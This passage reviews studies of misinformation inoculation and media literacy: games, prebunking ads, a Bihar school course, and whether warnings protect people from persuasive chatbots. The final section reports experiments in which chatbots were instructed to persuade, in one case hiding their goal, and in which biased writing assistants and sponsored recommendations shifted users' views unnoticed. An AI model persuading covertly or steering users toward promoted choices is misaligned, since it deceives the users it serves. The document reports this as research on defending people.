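Leder, Schellinger and colleagues (2024) acknowledge that inoculation games may affect how people judge real news, and in *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions* they tested whether exercises with feedback would help. In one experiment with 2,558 people, suspicion rose by 0.35 standard deviations among those who only played Bad News and by 0.16 among those who also did the exercises, according to figures that Seabrooke and colleagues list. Discernment hardly changed in either group.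 In another experiment, which had no control group, discernment rose by 0.19 after the game and exercises, and suspicion fell slightly.

Topic-specific inoculation may also avoid general distrust. *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries* tested a message that encouraged people to think about accuracy. The message made participants slightly better at recognising false statements against climate action, by 0.11 standard deviations. It had no comparable effect on their judgement of true statements, whether these supported climate action or argued for delay. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance.

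In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) taught people about 13 groups of persuasion strategies, such as appeals to fear or authority, and reminded some of them that using such a strategy does not make a claim false. The 749 American participants then rated 20 claims on a seven-point scale. Average belief in the true claims was almost identical in all five groups, at 5.08 to 5.09 points, including the group that learned the strategies without the reminder. So the lesson did not make people cynical, but the experiment does not show that the reminder was the reason.

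The gain in judgement was modest. People who had the lesson and the reminder rated true and false claims 0.23 points further apart than people who received no briefing, a difference that could be due to chance. The area under the curve rose from 0.76 to 0.80, which barely reached statistical significance. The benefit appeared mainly for claims that participants said were unfamiliar, where the gap widened by 0.42 points, compared with 0.04 for familiar ones. People most need help with unfamiliar claims because they have no knowledge of their own to check them against. However, a language model had written all the false claims, and participants rated them straight after the lesson.

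## How inoculation and media literacy teaching perform outside the laboratory

Most of the trials described so far tested people within minutes of the lesson, with questions that told them what to look for. Outside a study, a lesson has to work weeks later, on someone scrolling through a feed and thinking about something else. It also has to change what that person reads, believes or shares. The evidence for inoculation gets weaker with each of these requirements, and the most encouraging results come from a school course that lasted about four months.

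### How quickly protection fades

*Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) reports five experiments with 11,759 Americans on how long inoculation lasts in different formats.

In the first experiment, people read a written message that described the scientific consensus on climate change and refuted attempts to deny it. Immediately afterwards, or days later, they read a misleading petition suggesting that scientists disagree. They then estimated what percentage of climate scientists have concluded that humans are causing climate change (the correct answer is 97%). Among people who had not read the message, the petition lowered the average estimate from 84% to 80%. Among those who had just read it, the average rose from 85% to 92% despite the petition.

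In the second experiment, players of the game Bad News rated how reliable misleading posts were. The other three experiments used a video about emotionally manipulative language and tested how well people could tell manipulative posts from neutral ones. A 30-second version of the video worked as well as one lasting nearly two minutes.

About nine days after the lesson, some participants received a booster. The text group read the same message again, and the game group played a new five-minute chapter. In the last video experiment, the booster was the original video, one that warned of manipulation without explaining it, or one that repeated the explanation without the warning. The table gives the effects in standard deviations, compared with a control group.

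| Format | Straight after | After 8 or 9 days | After 29 days | After 29 days, with a booster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Game | 0.78 | 0.24 (could be chance) | No reliable effect | No reliable effect |
| Video (last experiment) | 0.30 | Not tested | 0.23 | 0.25 to 0.44 |

The game lost about two-thirds of its effect in nine days. Its groups averaged 135 people instead of the planned 220, so a small remaining effect may have gone undetected. The text did better, but its test was also the easiest. Its readers had learned about the scientific consensus and seen a refutation of the same kind of claim they met later, so they could do well by remembering the answer. People who played the game or watched the video were tested on posts they had never seen.

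In the two earlier video experiments the effect disappeared within about two weeks, but in the last one 78% of it remained after a month. This is probably because everyone in the last experiment took the test straight after the first video and again a month later, whereas the earlier experiments tested separate groups at each point. Maertens and colleagues think that answering the questions acted as a booster. If so, the one-month result applies to viewers who also practised by answering questions, which hardly anyone who sees such a video as an advertisement does.

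The researchers also gave people a 12-question quiz on the lesson and asked how motivated they felt to resist misinformation. Memory of the lesson predicted resistance better than motivation did, and boosters improved memory without raising motivation. Remembering a lesson seems to help, but it can't be all that matters. People who saw the whole video twice remembered at least as much as people who saw the reminder of the explanation, but they judged posts hardly better than people who had no booster (0.25 against 0.23), while those who saw the reminder scored 0.44.

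McGuire suggested that protection needs time to grow. These experiments suggest instead that it fades fastest soon after the lesson, as in ordinary forgetting. Maertens and colleagues accept that comparisons with medical vaccines could mislead people, because the effects of psychological inoculation are modest and wear off fairly quickly.

Many participants also dropped out before the later tests. Dropout ranged from 24% at one of the ten-day tests to 60% in the last video experiment. The people who stayed in that experiment had an average age of 53, compared with 46 in the earlier two. Dropout rates were similar in the treated and control groups, so dropout probably did not create the effects. But the results come from people willing to answer three surveys in a month, who may also be better than most at remembering a lesson.

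### Advertisements on YouTube and Instagram

The researchers who tested five inoculation videos in the laboratory in 2022 also ran videos as advertisements on YouTube. Within 24 hours, users took a quiz in which they had to name the manipulation technique in a headline. *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds* (van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues, 2026) reports that people who had seen a video did about 5 to 10 percentage points better than a control group. Google has since shown such videos to hundreds of millions of people.

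Van der Linden and colleagues tested a 19-second inoculation video on Instagram, where people scroll quickly and can skip an advertisement with one tap. The video warned about emotional manipulation, using the invented headline "Yoga linked to terrifying full body cancer" as a weakened example. In February 2025 it reached 375,597 British users aged 18 to 34. One to ten days later, they asked users in a one-question poll which technique another invented headline used. In the treatment group 59.6% answered correctly, compared with 38.2% in the control group. Five months later the figures were 66.4% and 44.0%.

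The study cannot establish that the 19-second video advertisement caused the 21-point gap. Instagram does not let advertisers assign users at random, so the researchers divided them by birth month, with those born in April, July or October as the control group. This was a sensible substitute, since birth month is presumably unrelated to how well people spot manipulation. But the treatment group included only users who had watched at least half the video, and just 12% of those it reached did so. The study therefore compared people who had chosen to watch a lesson about manipulation with a control group that had not been selected in this way.

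Only 0.85% of the treatment group and 0.34% of the control group answered the poll. Meta's software may have widened the difference by showing advertisements to the people most likely to respond.

The poll question was also weak. It offered two options, so guessing would have been right half the time, yet only 38% of the control group answered correctly. Something about the question evidently drew people to the wrong answer. The treatment group did only about 10 points better than chance. The poll also included no honest headline, so there is no way to tell whether viewers would have seen manipulation in one of those too.

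The strangest result is that the gap on Instagram had not shrunk after five months, whereas laboratory participants, who sat through the whole lesson, lost much of the benefit within weeks. Van der Linden and colleagues suggest that a lesson about a single technique is easier to remember, and concede that more motivated users may have answered the second poll. A simpler explanation is that the two groups differed from the start because of who chose to watch, and that difference would not fade. The second poll cannot show which explanation is right, because it probably reached different people from the first.

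Even if the video caused the whole gap, the average gain across everyone it reached was much smaller, about 2.6 points if the 88% who skipped most of it learned nothing. That might still be worth buying, since a thousand showings cost $8.25. Google's Jigsaw unit, which promotes this kind of campaign, funded the study.

### From spotting a tactic to acting differently

The YouTube and Instagram polls measured only whether people could name a technique. Someone may recognise fearmongering in a headline and still believe it, or share it because it suits their side. The Instagram study also recorded one action, clicking on a link to learn more about inoculation. Users in the treatment group did this 0.31% of the time, compared with 0.11% in the control group, a difference of two clicks per thousand showings. These clicks came from people who had already shown an interest by watching the video.

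*Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour* (Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues, 2025) describes two advertising campaigns run on Twitter in 2021 and 2022, aimed at 967,640 accounts. Half the accounts were meant to see the 30-second video about emotional language, and the other half a video about how children learn. The researchers then tracked what these accounts posted and reposted.

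The researchers found no improvement. In the first campaign, 0.47% of posts with links led to unreliable sites in both the treatment and control groups. In the second, the treatment group posted and reposted no less anger or fear than the control group. In the few statistically significant differences, the treatment group did worse, which the researchers attributed to chance.

This is weak evidence about whether the video works, because hardly anyone in the treatment group saw it. For privacy reasons, Twitter showed the advertisements to only about 30% of the accounts on the researchers' list and filled the rest of the audience with similar users. About a quarter of the targeted users counted as having seen a video, so at most 7.5% of the list saw one, and nobody knows which accounts those were. If the video had cut the sharing of unreliable links by a fifth among people who saw it, the average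 for the whole group would have fallen from 0.470% to 0.463%, a change that ordinary variation could easily hide.

The choice of users may have made an effect harder to find. The researchers describe them as people who had shared misinformation, but selected them for following accounts with at least one post flagged by Twitter's volunteer fact-checkers. Many may have shared no misinformation themselves, so there was no such sharing to reduce.

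Roozenbeek and colleagues also give reasons to expect little change in sharing even from a lesson shown to everybody. The lesson can help only people who share misleading content by mistake, and research they cite suggests that most sharers act from partisanship or habit instead. The person must also be willing to watch, take the lesson in, come across misleading content later, and still remember the lesson at that point. If half of all users met each of these five conditions, and the conditions were independent, only about three in a hundred would meet them all.

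Their data also give reason for caution about other studies of sharing. When they compared the groups over different periods, from one hour to several days around the start of the campaign, significant effects appeared, vanished or changed direction. Earlier studies often chose such periods without planning them in advance. A researcher who reported only the most favorable few hours could have claimed that the campaign worked, even though the data showed almost no success.

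One of the few trials to find a lasting change in sharing used a quiz that teaches people to spot trolls (fake accounts run to mislead or provoke). Lees and colleagues found that people who took the quiz reposted less for the following week, but they reposted less of everything, which suggests general caution rather than better selection.

#### Avoiding a bad source and resisting it

Choosing what to read is closer to everyday behavior than identifying a manipulation tactic is. In *Inoculation discourages consumption of news from unreliable sources*, Chun, Durbin and colleagues randomly assigned 3,007 Americans to read either an inoculation text or a short article about an airline. The inoculation text warned about fake experts, people presented as authorities in fields they know little about. It used the tobacco industry as its main example and briefly covered climate change and genetically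 modified food. Participants then said which of four headlines on each subject they would click on.

The inoculation raised the share who chose a headline with a reliable source from 63.6% to 73.4% for climate change and from 57.3% to 61.3% for modified food. Nearly all of this gain came from avoiding the bad headlines. Inoculated people were less willing to click on each headline that featured a fake expert, but not generally more willing to click on the reliable ones. They even put less trust in a true headline saying that 90 Nobel laureates had found modified food safe. The researchers suspect that readers mistook the laureates for fake experts, which is understandable because a chemistry prize does not make someone an authority on food. Participants only said which headlines they would choose and did not have to read anything they selected.

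Participants next read a misleading article about one of the two subjects, and the lesson did not reliably protect them. On a four-point scale, the article made beliefs about climate change less accurate by 0.087 points among people who had not had the lesson and by 0.054 among those who had. For modified food, the figures were 0.115 and 0.064. The lesson may have reduced the damage by around 40%, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out that it prevented nearly all of it or none. Chun and colleagues conclude that inoculation "fails to neutralize misinformation". A safer conclusion is that inoculated people were still misled to some degree, and that the study was too small to tell whether they were misled less than the others.

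This seems to contradict the text experiment by Maertens and colleagues, in which a similar petition did no harm to people who had just read the inoculation. But their text addressed the claim in the petition, whereas Chun and colleagues mostly taught people to distrust a type of source. Readers who already know what is wrong with a claim don't have to judge it when they see it.

#### Rumours before an election

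Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues also refuted particular claims in *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors* (2026), a study run in the last days of the 2024 American presidential campaign. The team, led from the California Institute of Technology, gave 5,432 registered voters either a refutation of rumours about election fraud or a placebo about another aspect of voting. GPT-4o wrote the material and delivered it as an article or a chatbot conversation. Everyone then read two published articles promoting rumours, either about votes by non-citizens or about dead people on the electoral roll, and rated their agreement with them from 0 to 10.

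The average rating was 4.7 before the experiment. After people read the rumour articles, it rose by about 0.19 points in the placebo group and fell by about 0.13 among those who had first read or discussed the refutation. When the researchers surveyed 4,385 of the voters again about a week after the election, the difference between the groups had shrunk from 0.32 points to 0.20. This effect is small compared with the gap between Republicans, who started at about 7, and Democrats, who started at about 2.5. It is still useful evidence because the rumours were real and the voters were hearing about the same subject elsewhere.

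Belief in the rumours that a participant's material had not covered also fell, by 0.48 points at first and 0.44 a week later. The researchers interpret this as a sign of broader resistance, although the two sets of rumours were similar, since both cast doubt on who had voted.

The refutation also raised trust in the national count by 0.16 points before the election, but the researchers could not detect this gain afterwards. After the Republican candidate won, Republicans' trust rose by roughly a full point relative to other voters', far more than any lesson achieved. An article reduced belief in rumours about as well as a conversation did, but only about one participant in nine received the article, so the experiment could have missed a modest difference. It measured beliefs, so it does not show whether anybody became less likely to repeat a rumour.

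### Tips and one-off lessons

Media literacy teaching is broader than inoculation and covers how to judge a source, check a claim and recognise bias in the media and in oneself. Governments and companies promoted it before anyone had much evidence that it worked. In India, for example, WhatsApp and a trade association announced plans to train nearly 100,000 people to spot misinformation (*A digital media literacy intervention increases discernment between mainstream and false news*, 2020).

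Some of the first large-scale evidence on media literacy teaching came from a study in the United States and India, in which participants spent a few minutes reading six strategies for identifying false stories. In India, discernment rose by 0.11 standard deviations among people who used the internet, most of them urban English speakers. The researchers found no effect when people delivered the tips face to face to Indians who were mostly offline. *Countering Misinformation Early* (Amar, Badrinathan and colleagues, 2025) reports these results and two similarly disappointing ones, from a one-hour media literacy session in India and an inoculation lesson adapted for use without the internet.

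These failures may mean that people believe what suits their identity and no lesson will change that, or that an hour of teaching is too short. Amar and colleagues point out that governments were paying for teachers to meet the same class repeatedly, but researchers had hardly tested this kind of teaching. The longest treatment among their examples of earlier research lasted an hour.

### Four months of classes in Bihar

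They therefore organised a course on misinformation with a government agency in Bihar, India's poorest state. The study enrolled 13,592 pupils aged 13 to 18 in 583 villages, and the researchers assigned about half, village by village, to the course. The others took conversational English, so that both groups spent the same time with a teacher and classmates. Families had signed up before the assignment, without knowing which course their child would get.

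The misinformation course consisted of four 90-minute classes over 14 weeks, with homework in between. Pupils learned what misinformation is, what harm it does, how their own biases and those of the media distort judgement, and how to check a source before sharing a claim. In the last class they practised talking to relatives who spread falsehoods. One pupil played a parent who repeats a false health claim at dinner, and another had to respond politely, which is hard where children are not supposed to contradict their elders. The examples all concerned health, a serious matter locally, since 55% of the control group believed that exorcism can cure snake bites.

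In the weeks after the course, the researchers visited pupils at home and asked them to judge eight claims, six of which had not come up in class. They compared everyone assigned to the course with everyone assigned to English, including pupils who had skipped classes. Only 53% attended all four. This is the stricter comparison that the Instagram study avoided by leaving out people who did not watch, and it makes the results more convincing:

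- Pupils were better at telling true claims from false ones, by 0.32 standard deviations.
- They said they would share true claims rather than false ones more consistently, by 0.21.
- They were better at choosing which sources to trust, also by 0.21.
- They relied less on unproven remedies and had more confidence in vaccines, again by 0.21.

About four months after the course, the researchers telephoned a random sample of 2,059 pupils. The gain in judging health claims was still 0.26. Pupils who had taken the course were also 0.31 better at judging political claims that had circulated during India's general election that spring, though the classes had avoided politics. None of the videos or games has been shown to carry over to a new subject after so long.

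The pupils seem to have kept a way of approaching claims, which may explain why the benefit outlasted that of a game or video. They had not relied on memorising the lessons, as they were no better than the control group at explaining concepts such as confirmation bias.

The pupils' parents also became better at judging health claims, by 0.27 standard deviations. They gained as much as the pupils did, although they had attended no classes. Handouts and homework brought the material into the home, and the role-play had prepared pupils to raise the subject. Still, it seems unlikely that a handout would teach a parent as much as the classes taught the child, so the finding needs to be replicated elsewhere.

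Nearly all the improvement came from pupils rejecting more false claims. At first they also doubted true claims slightly more, but this effect had disappeared four months later. The true health claims were very easy, such as that smoking causes lung cancer, and almost everyone accepted them, so the test was unlikely to reveal harmful suspicion. Amar and colleagues argue that some extra doubt is reasonable in Bihar, where pupils began by trusting almost everything they heard. Studies in other countries have instead found that people start out doubting true news more than they believe false news.

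#### What pupils did differently

The evidence on behaviour is much weaker. Most of the results, including the pupils' plans for sharing, came from survey answers. The researchers added two choices meant to involve some sacrifice. Pupils could enter a lottery for a subscription to either a respected newspaper or an entertainment magazine, and they could volunteer as "truth ambassadors" to correct rumours in their community during a crisis. Taken together, these choices showed no effect. Boys who had taken the course responded more positively than boys who had not, and the researchers suggest that custom makes it harder for girls to take on a public role. However, the difference between boys and girls could be due to chance. Amar and colleagues wanted to check whether more pupils got vaccinated, but they could not obtain the records.

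It is also unclear which part of the course worked. It combined new information, practice, classmates, a government certificate and unusually good teachers. The organisers chose 50 teachers from 400 applicants, including journalists and fact-checkers, and recruited the English teachers separately. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from the teachers rather than the syllabus.

The full course cost about $4.84 per pupil, and Amar and colleagues estimate that repeating it with existing public school teachers would cost less than $1. But they had avoided using those teachers because so many were overworked or absent, so the cheaper version might not produce the same results.

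A follow-up study in Brazilian public schools will compare two ways of teaching media literacy, according to an article by Chana R. Schoenberger. The article also mentions two obstacles that better teaching would not remove. Politicians who benefit from misinformation may not want schools to teach children to detect it, and nobody has found an obvious way to give a course like this to adults.

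## Whether people can be prepared for AI persuaders

The lessons described so far prepared people for misleading posts, articles and rumours. Unlike these, a chatbot can answer objections, and it can produce dozens of claims in a single conversation. In several recent experiments, researchers gave people a warning or a lesson before exposing them to an AI that tried to influence them. Some of these measures removed about half of the AI's effect, while others that sound very similar removed almost none.

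### A warning about motives

Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested a warning of a few sentences on 3,208 Americans. The warning said that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, that someone can "prompt" them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may stress one side of an issue. People read it just before a conversation of at least three exchanges with a chatbot instructed to change their view.

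In one experiment, 1,992 people discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1, which used either facts or emotional appeals. In the other, 1,216 people discussed one of fifteen political questions, such as the death penalty or the minimum wage, with Grok 4.5. Across both experiments, the warning reduced the change in people's attitudes by 2.06 points on a scale from 0 to 100, a reduction of 48% (plausible range 37% to 60%).

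People who saw no warning moved by 8.42 points on average, and 2.06 is about a quarter of that, not half. The figures differ because Orchinik and Rand calculated a percentage for each topic and style of argument and then averaged the percentages, rather than dividing one overall average by another. The 8.42 is also very uncertain, since the true average could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5 to 16.3. The chatbot nearly always argued against a participant's starting position, so part of the movement was probably the drift towards the middle that occurs when people with strong views answer a question twice. No warning would prevent that drift, so it makes the warning look less effective than it was. "About half" is therefore a rough figure, but the warning clearly had an effect.

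Some people in the second experiment also learned which side the chatbot would take. The general warning reduced the change by 3.23 points and the more specific one by 3.50, so the extra detail added almost nothing, as in the older research on forewarning.

Trust in AI fell by only 0.83 points out of 100 with the warning, a difference that could be due to chance. But both experiments used chatbots that argued one side of a contested issue, so they cannot show whether the warning would also make people resist a chatbot that was right.

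### Labels that say only "AI"

A simpler measure is to tell people that a machine produced what they are reading. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read a message by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human expert had, and told the rest nothing. The messages raised support by 9.74 points on average. Compared with no label, the AI label changed this by 0.11 points, and its true effect was probably less than 2 points in either direction. Nearly 95% of people believed the labels, so disbelief does not explain the result.

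Older studies had mixed results. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes one in which people judged arguments less persuasive if they carried an AI label, and another in which the label made little difference to messages tailored to the reader's personality. Gallegos and colleagues measured the change in people's views, which is different from how persuasive people judge an argument to be.

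Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, compared a label with a fuller disclosure. In their study, 1,500 British participants talked to a chatbot that represented a campaign for one of 60 policies. One group saw no notice, a second saw a prominent "AI-generated" label before and during the conversation, and a third saw the label and the chatbot's actual instructions. Those instructions included the position it would argue for, its method and a direction to hide its goal.

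Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points without a notice, by 13.1 with the label and by 6.3 with the instructions. The label probably failed because it gave people no new information. At least 98% of participants in every group knew that they had talked to an AI, and almost 30% of those who saw no label later remembered seeing one.

People who read the instructions argued back more and rated the conversation as more manipulative, but they were no angrier than the others and did not cut the conversation short. The disclosure revealed the chatbot's aim, its method and its order to conceal the aim all at once, so the experiment cannot show which of these mattered. The disclosure removed 6 or 7 points, but it might remove fewer on other subjects, because Rauchfleisch and Jungherr chose issues on which chatbots had previously been especially persuasive.

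### Resisting a chatbot that is right

*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) reports an experiment in which the chatbot had the better case. The participants were 2,144 Americans who each held at least one belief that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. The researchers instructed ChatGPT to persuade them of the economists' view in three rounds of conversation while remaining truthful.

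Beforehand, some Republican participants read that ChatGPT's training data leaned left, and some Democratic participants read that it leaned right. A stronger version added true details about OpenAI's Sam Altman, such as his donations to the opposing side, and a photograph of him with Donald Trump or the Democrat Nancy Pelosi.

ChatGPT lowered agreement with the mistaken belief by 1.20 points on a 0-to-4 scale without any message, and by 0.86 points, 28% less, after the stronger message. The share of people who gave up the belief altogether fell from 34.4% to 22.1%. The milder message reduced persuasion by 23%. People who read the stronger message wrote more and argued more but did not become more dismissive. They also trusted AI slightly less afterwards, by 0.10 standard deviations, and were less willing to let it challenge their opinions again.

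This protection kept people from a correction. A warning can also be one-sided. DiGiuseppe and Robison could make the same chatbot look biased to either party by choosing which true facts to mention, and a politician who dislikes what chatbots tell voters could do the same.

A fourth group read a more even-handed caution, which said that AI systems may show bias despite their developers' efforts and that people should treat them as helpful tools, not final authorities. This had no detectable effect, although it resembles Orchinik and Rand's warning. Their warning, however, described someone using the model to persuade or manipulate, whereas the caution described unintended flaws. People may discount a source more readily for having a motive than for being imperfect. The two experiments also differed in topics and measures, so this comparison is only suggestive.

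People can also resist a chatbot without being warned about it first. *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM‐Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation* (Wardle, Brown and Scales, 2026) draws on transcripts from an earlier study of DebunkBot, a chatbot that tried to talk people out of conspiracy theories. Some participants dismissed it as naive. One told it, "You interpret everything as sunshine and rainbows but the world is much darker." Others objected that it believed whatever anyone wrote, or that it relied on official sources they did not trust.

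Such objections have some basis, because a language model does depend on what other people have written. But someone who assumes every source is gullible can dismiss any evidence. Wardle and colleagues found that resistance was central among those most invested in a conspiracy theory. They argue that researchers should ask people beforehand what they think a chatbot knows and whose interests it serves, because one person may hear expertise in an answer that another hears as a company script. Their examples illustrate how people resist but do not show how common each kind of resistance is.

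### Fifteen minutes as a language model

A lesson in how language models work might give people better reasons for doubt than a warning can. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested LLMimic, a game lasting about 15 minutes in which players act as a language model in training. They predict the next word, imitate sample answers and pick the reply that a reward model would prefer. They also see how models learn stereotypes and produce persuasive messages. The control group watched a video about the history of AI.

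Each of the 274 participants then chatted with one of three chatbots. One asked for donations to Save the Children, one tried to get money by any means for no particular cause, and one recommended hotels while promoting some of them as "Featured".

Playing the game lowered the odds of being persuaded by 42%. Odds are the chance of being persuaded divided by the chance of not being persuaded, so if 50 of 100 people in the control group had been persuaded, about 37 of 100 players would have been. The evidence is thin, because the result was only just statistically significant (p = .045) and the true reduction in the odds could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 65%.

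Persuasion fell in all three settings, including the honest appeal for charity, but each setting had only about 45 people per group, so the separate results are unreliable. Among people who agreed to pay, players gave more to the charity than the control group did ($71.81 against $62.54) and less to the chatbot with no cause ($43.18 against $60.82), which hints at better judgement. But none of the money was real, and these averages leave out everyone who refused.

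It is also unclear why the game worked. Players rated their own AI literacy more highly than the control group did, but people with higher ratings were no harder to persuade. Trust in AI did not explain the effect either, because it fell by similar amounts in both groups. The game contained examples of manipulation and the video apparently did not, so the game may have acted partly as a long forewarning.

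*From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (Komissarov, 2026) proposes a fuller course based on McGuire's theory. Learners encounter mild versions of what can go wrong with AI, such as flattery and invented facts, in tasks where mistakes do little harm. The most important of the course's eight learning outcomes is deciding whether to accept an answer, check it or take the question to a human expert. Komissarov argues that students who have been fooled by a chatbot resist better than those who have only heard that it can happen. He offers informal observations from his own teaching and says that nobody has tested the theory on AI.

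Orchinik and Rand's results count somewhat against his argument, because just telling people had a sizeable effect, at least for the next few minutes. But he is concerned with a different problem. He cites an analysis of 1.5 million conversations with Claude in which users gave higher ratings to conversations that were more likely to distort their beliefs or decisions. People who enjoy such answers may not think of the chatbot as a persuader, so they may not think a warning about persuaders applies to them.

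### Where warnings achieved little

Williams-Ceci and colleagues (2026), in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, studied an influence that people easily overlook. In two experiments, 2,582 people wrote about public issues, such as the death penalty and voting rights for felons, while an assistant suggested ways to finish their sentences. The writers' attitudes moved towards the side that the suggestions favoured.

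Most participants did not notice the bias. According to The Transmitter, most called the suggestions reasonable and balanced. Neither warning people about the bias beforehand nor telling them afterwards reduced the effect. The suggestions influenced people more than the same material presented as ordinary text, so part of the effect seems to come from writing with the assistant.

People may even accept a distortion they can see. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had 2,939 people write political paragraphs with and without AI help. Readers thought the writers were more opinionated when they had used AI. The writers objected to many such distortions but still preferred the AI-assisted text after the researchers made them aware of the problem.

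Warnings about personalised advertising have also had little effect. In *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) showed people in Britain real political advertisements from Facebook, some of which matched their personality. In three experiments with 666, 432 and 669 people, a pop-up covered some of the matching advertisements until participants closed it. In the later experiments, its text described the advertisement's style as seemingly tailored to appeal to them, probably through psychological microtargeting. People rated the matching advertisements more persuasive than the others, and the pop-up made no meaningful difference. The experiments were large enough to detect a 5% reduction in those ratings.

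An earlier lesson, described in *Boosting people’s ability to detect microtargeted advertising*, helped people recognise microtargeted advertisements by teaching them about their own personality. But as Carrella and colleagues point out, the study measured only recognition, not whether the advertisements became less persuasive. Researchers also disagree about whether targeting makes messages more persuasive. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) found that messages GPT-4 had tailored to individuals were no more persuasive than its generic ones. If tailoring adds no persuasive power, warning people about it would do little to protect them.

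*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports two experiments that measured what people chose. In them, 2,012 regular readers of e-books each picked one to receive from a large catalogue. The researchers had secretly designated a random fifth of the books as sponsored. The right-hand column of the table gives participants' average accuracy in naming the promoted books, counting those who noticed no promotion as zero.

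| How participants found a book | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in naming promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine that ranked sponsored books high | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot that argued for sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot that argued for them but hid its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

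The warning and labels reduced the choice of sponsored books by 5.7 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance. People choosing at random would have picked sponsored books 20% of the time, so the persuasive chatbot had added about 41 points. By a rough calculation, the warning and labels could plausibly have removed at most 12 or 13 of those points, well under half.

Afterwards, the researchers explained the scheme and let people exchange their book for a dollar. The share who kept the book fell by about 5 percentage points, and it fell just as much among those who had seen the warning and labels. Those people had apparently not understood what the labels meant for the advice they were getting.

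### Whether people need an argument to resist

One explanation for these results is that a warning helps when people can recognise an argument and answer it. This fits the political conversations well, since warned participants argued back more in both experiments that checked. Someone who knows that a chatbot is meant to persuade them to support a policy can look for weak points in its claims, but they have much less to answer when a suggestion completes their own sentence.

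But a warning can fail even when the message contains an argument. The messages that Gallegos and colleagues tested argued openly for a policy, and labeling them as AI-written did not make them less persuasive. Readers learned who had written the message but got no reason to doubt it. A warning therefore seems to work only if people also learn something new from it about what the persuader wants. This could explain why the microtargeting pop-ups failed. Readers already know that a political advertisement is meant to persuade them, and they learned from the pop-up only that the ad's style suited them, which is difficult to refute.

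The bookshop result is harder to explain. Shoppers had been warned that the chatbot would promote some books, and it argued openly for them, yet most people still chose a promoted book. Perhaps they had no opinion to defend about books they had not read, and lost little by accepting a promoted one. In the older research, too, warnings worked only when people had a personal stake in the subject. But adding this condition makes the explanation harder to disprove, because when a warning fails, one can nearly always decide afterwards that people had too little at stake. A fair test would keep the topic the same and randomly vary both whether people are warned and whether the AI argues openly or works through suggestions.

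Warnings may also partly change what people are willing to report. Someone who has just read that a chatbot will try to manipulate them may not want to admit that it succeeded. The clearest successes come mainly from attitude ratings, whereas the bookshop experiments recorded a real choice and found little protection. Orchinik and Rand's housing experiment included a decision about where a donation should go, but only as one of five items in its attitude score.

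### Practising on a chatbot

If arguing back protects people, practice should help. Szabó, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational Inoculation to Enhance Resistance to Misinformation*, built MindFort, a system in which a chatbot puts forward a misconception and then helps the user refute it. For each of four true beliefs, such as the value of exercise for mental health, participants either debated with the chatbot, wrote their own refutation, read a supportive essay or did nothing. They then read an essay attacking the belief. The 61 people in the analysis went through all four conditions and rated their certainty on McGuire's 15-point scale.

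| Preparation | Change during preparation | Change after the attack | Change over the whole lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | −2.18 | −2.23 |
| Reading | 0.29 | −1.80 | −0.54 |
| Writing | −0.34 | −1.62 | −1.64 |
| Debate with the chatbot | 0.24 | −0.50 | −1.35 |

After the attack, people who had debated lost much less certainty than they did without preparation. The difference between these two conditions was statistically significant (p = .001), but the difference across all four conditions was not (p = .09). A further analysis that allowed for differences between people and topics found no reliable benefit from any kind of preparation.

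In the table, the changes during preparation and after the attack should add up to the change over the whole lesson, but they don't. For the debate they add up to −0.26, while the reported total is −1.35, and for reading they add up to −1.51, while the reported total is −0.54. This is probably because the researchers removed extreme scores separately for each measure. The debate protected people best by one measure and the supportive essay did by another, so the ranking depends heavily on whose scores were left out.

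The attack was also a fixed essay, presented immediately after the practice. Szabó and colleagues have shown that people can practise this way and find it about as engaging as the alternatives. Nobody has yet tested whether this practice helps against a chatbot that can reply.

### Warnings that come much earlier, and influence that nobody announces

All the experiments that tried a protective measure against an AI gave people the measure and tested them in the same session. Outside a study, a campaign that hides its aim has no reason to show a warning first, so people would often have to remember one from days or months before. Inoculation games and videos, which take longer and teach more, lost much of their effect within weeks unless people also practised. The effect of a warning a few sentences long may fade even sooner. Showing the warning before every conversation would remove the need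 to remember it, but Rauchfleisch and Jungherr expect that people may get used to such notices and stop responding to them.

Participants also had to read the warning and continue the conversation. People outside the study might skip the warning, or read it and leave. Leaving would protect them completely from a manipulative chatbot, but they would miss whatever they could have learned from an honest one.

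Even less is known about warnings against stealth persuasion. In the eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues, slanted remarks during everyday use moved attitudes by only 0.034 standard deviations. A general warning might lead users to look out for such remarks, or it might do as little as it did for people using the biased writing assistant. Testing whether a warning halved so small an effect would take more than 50,000 people in each group. Repeating the side experiment with slanted answers about social media would take only about 2,000 per group, because its effect was about five times as large.

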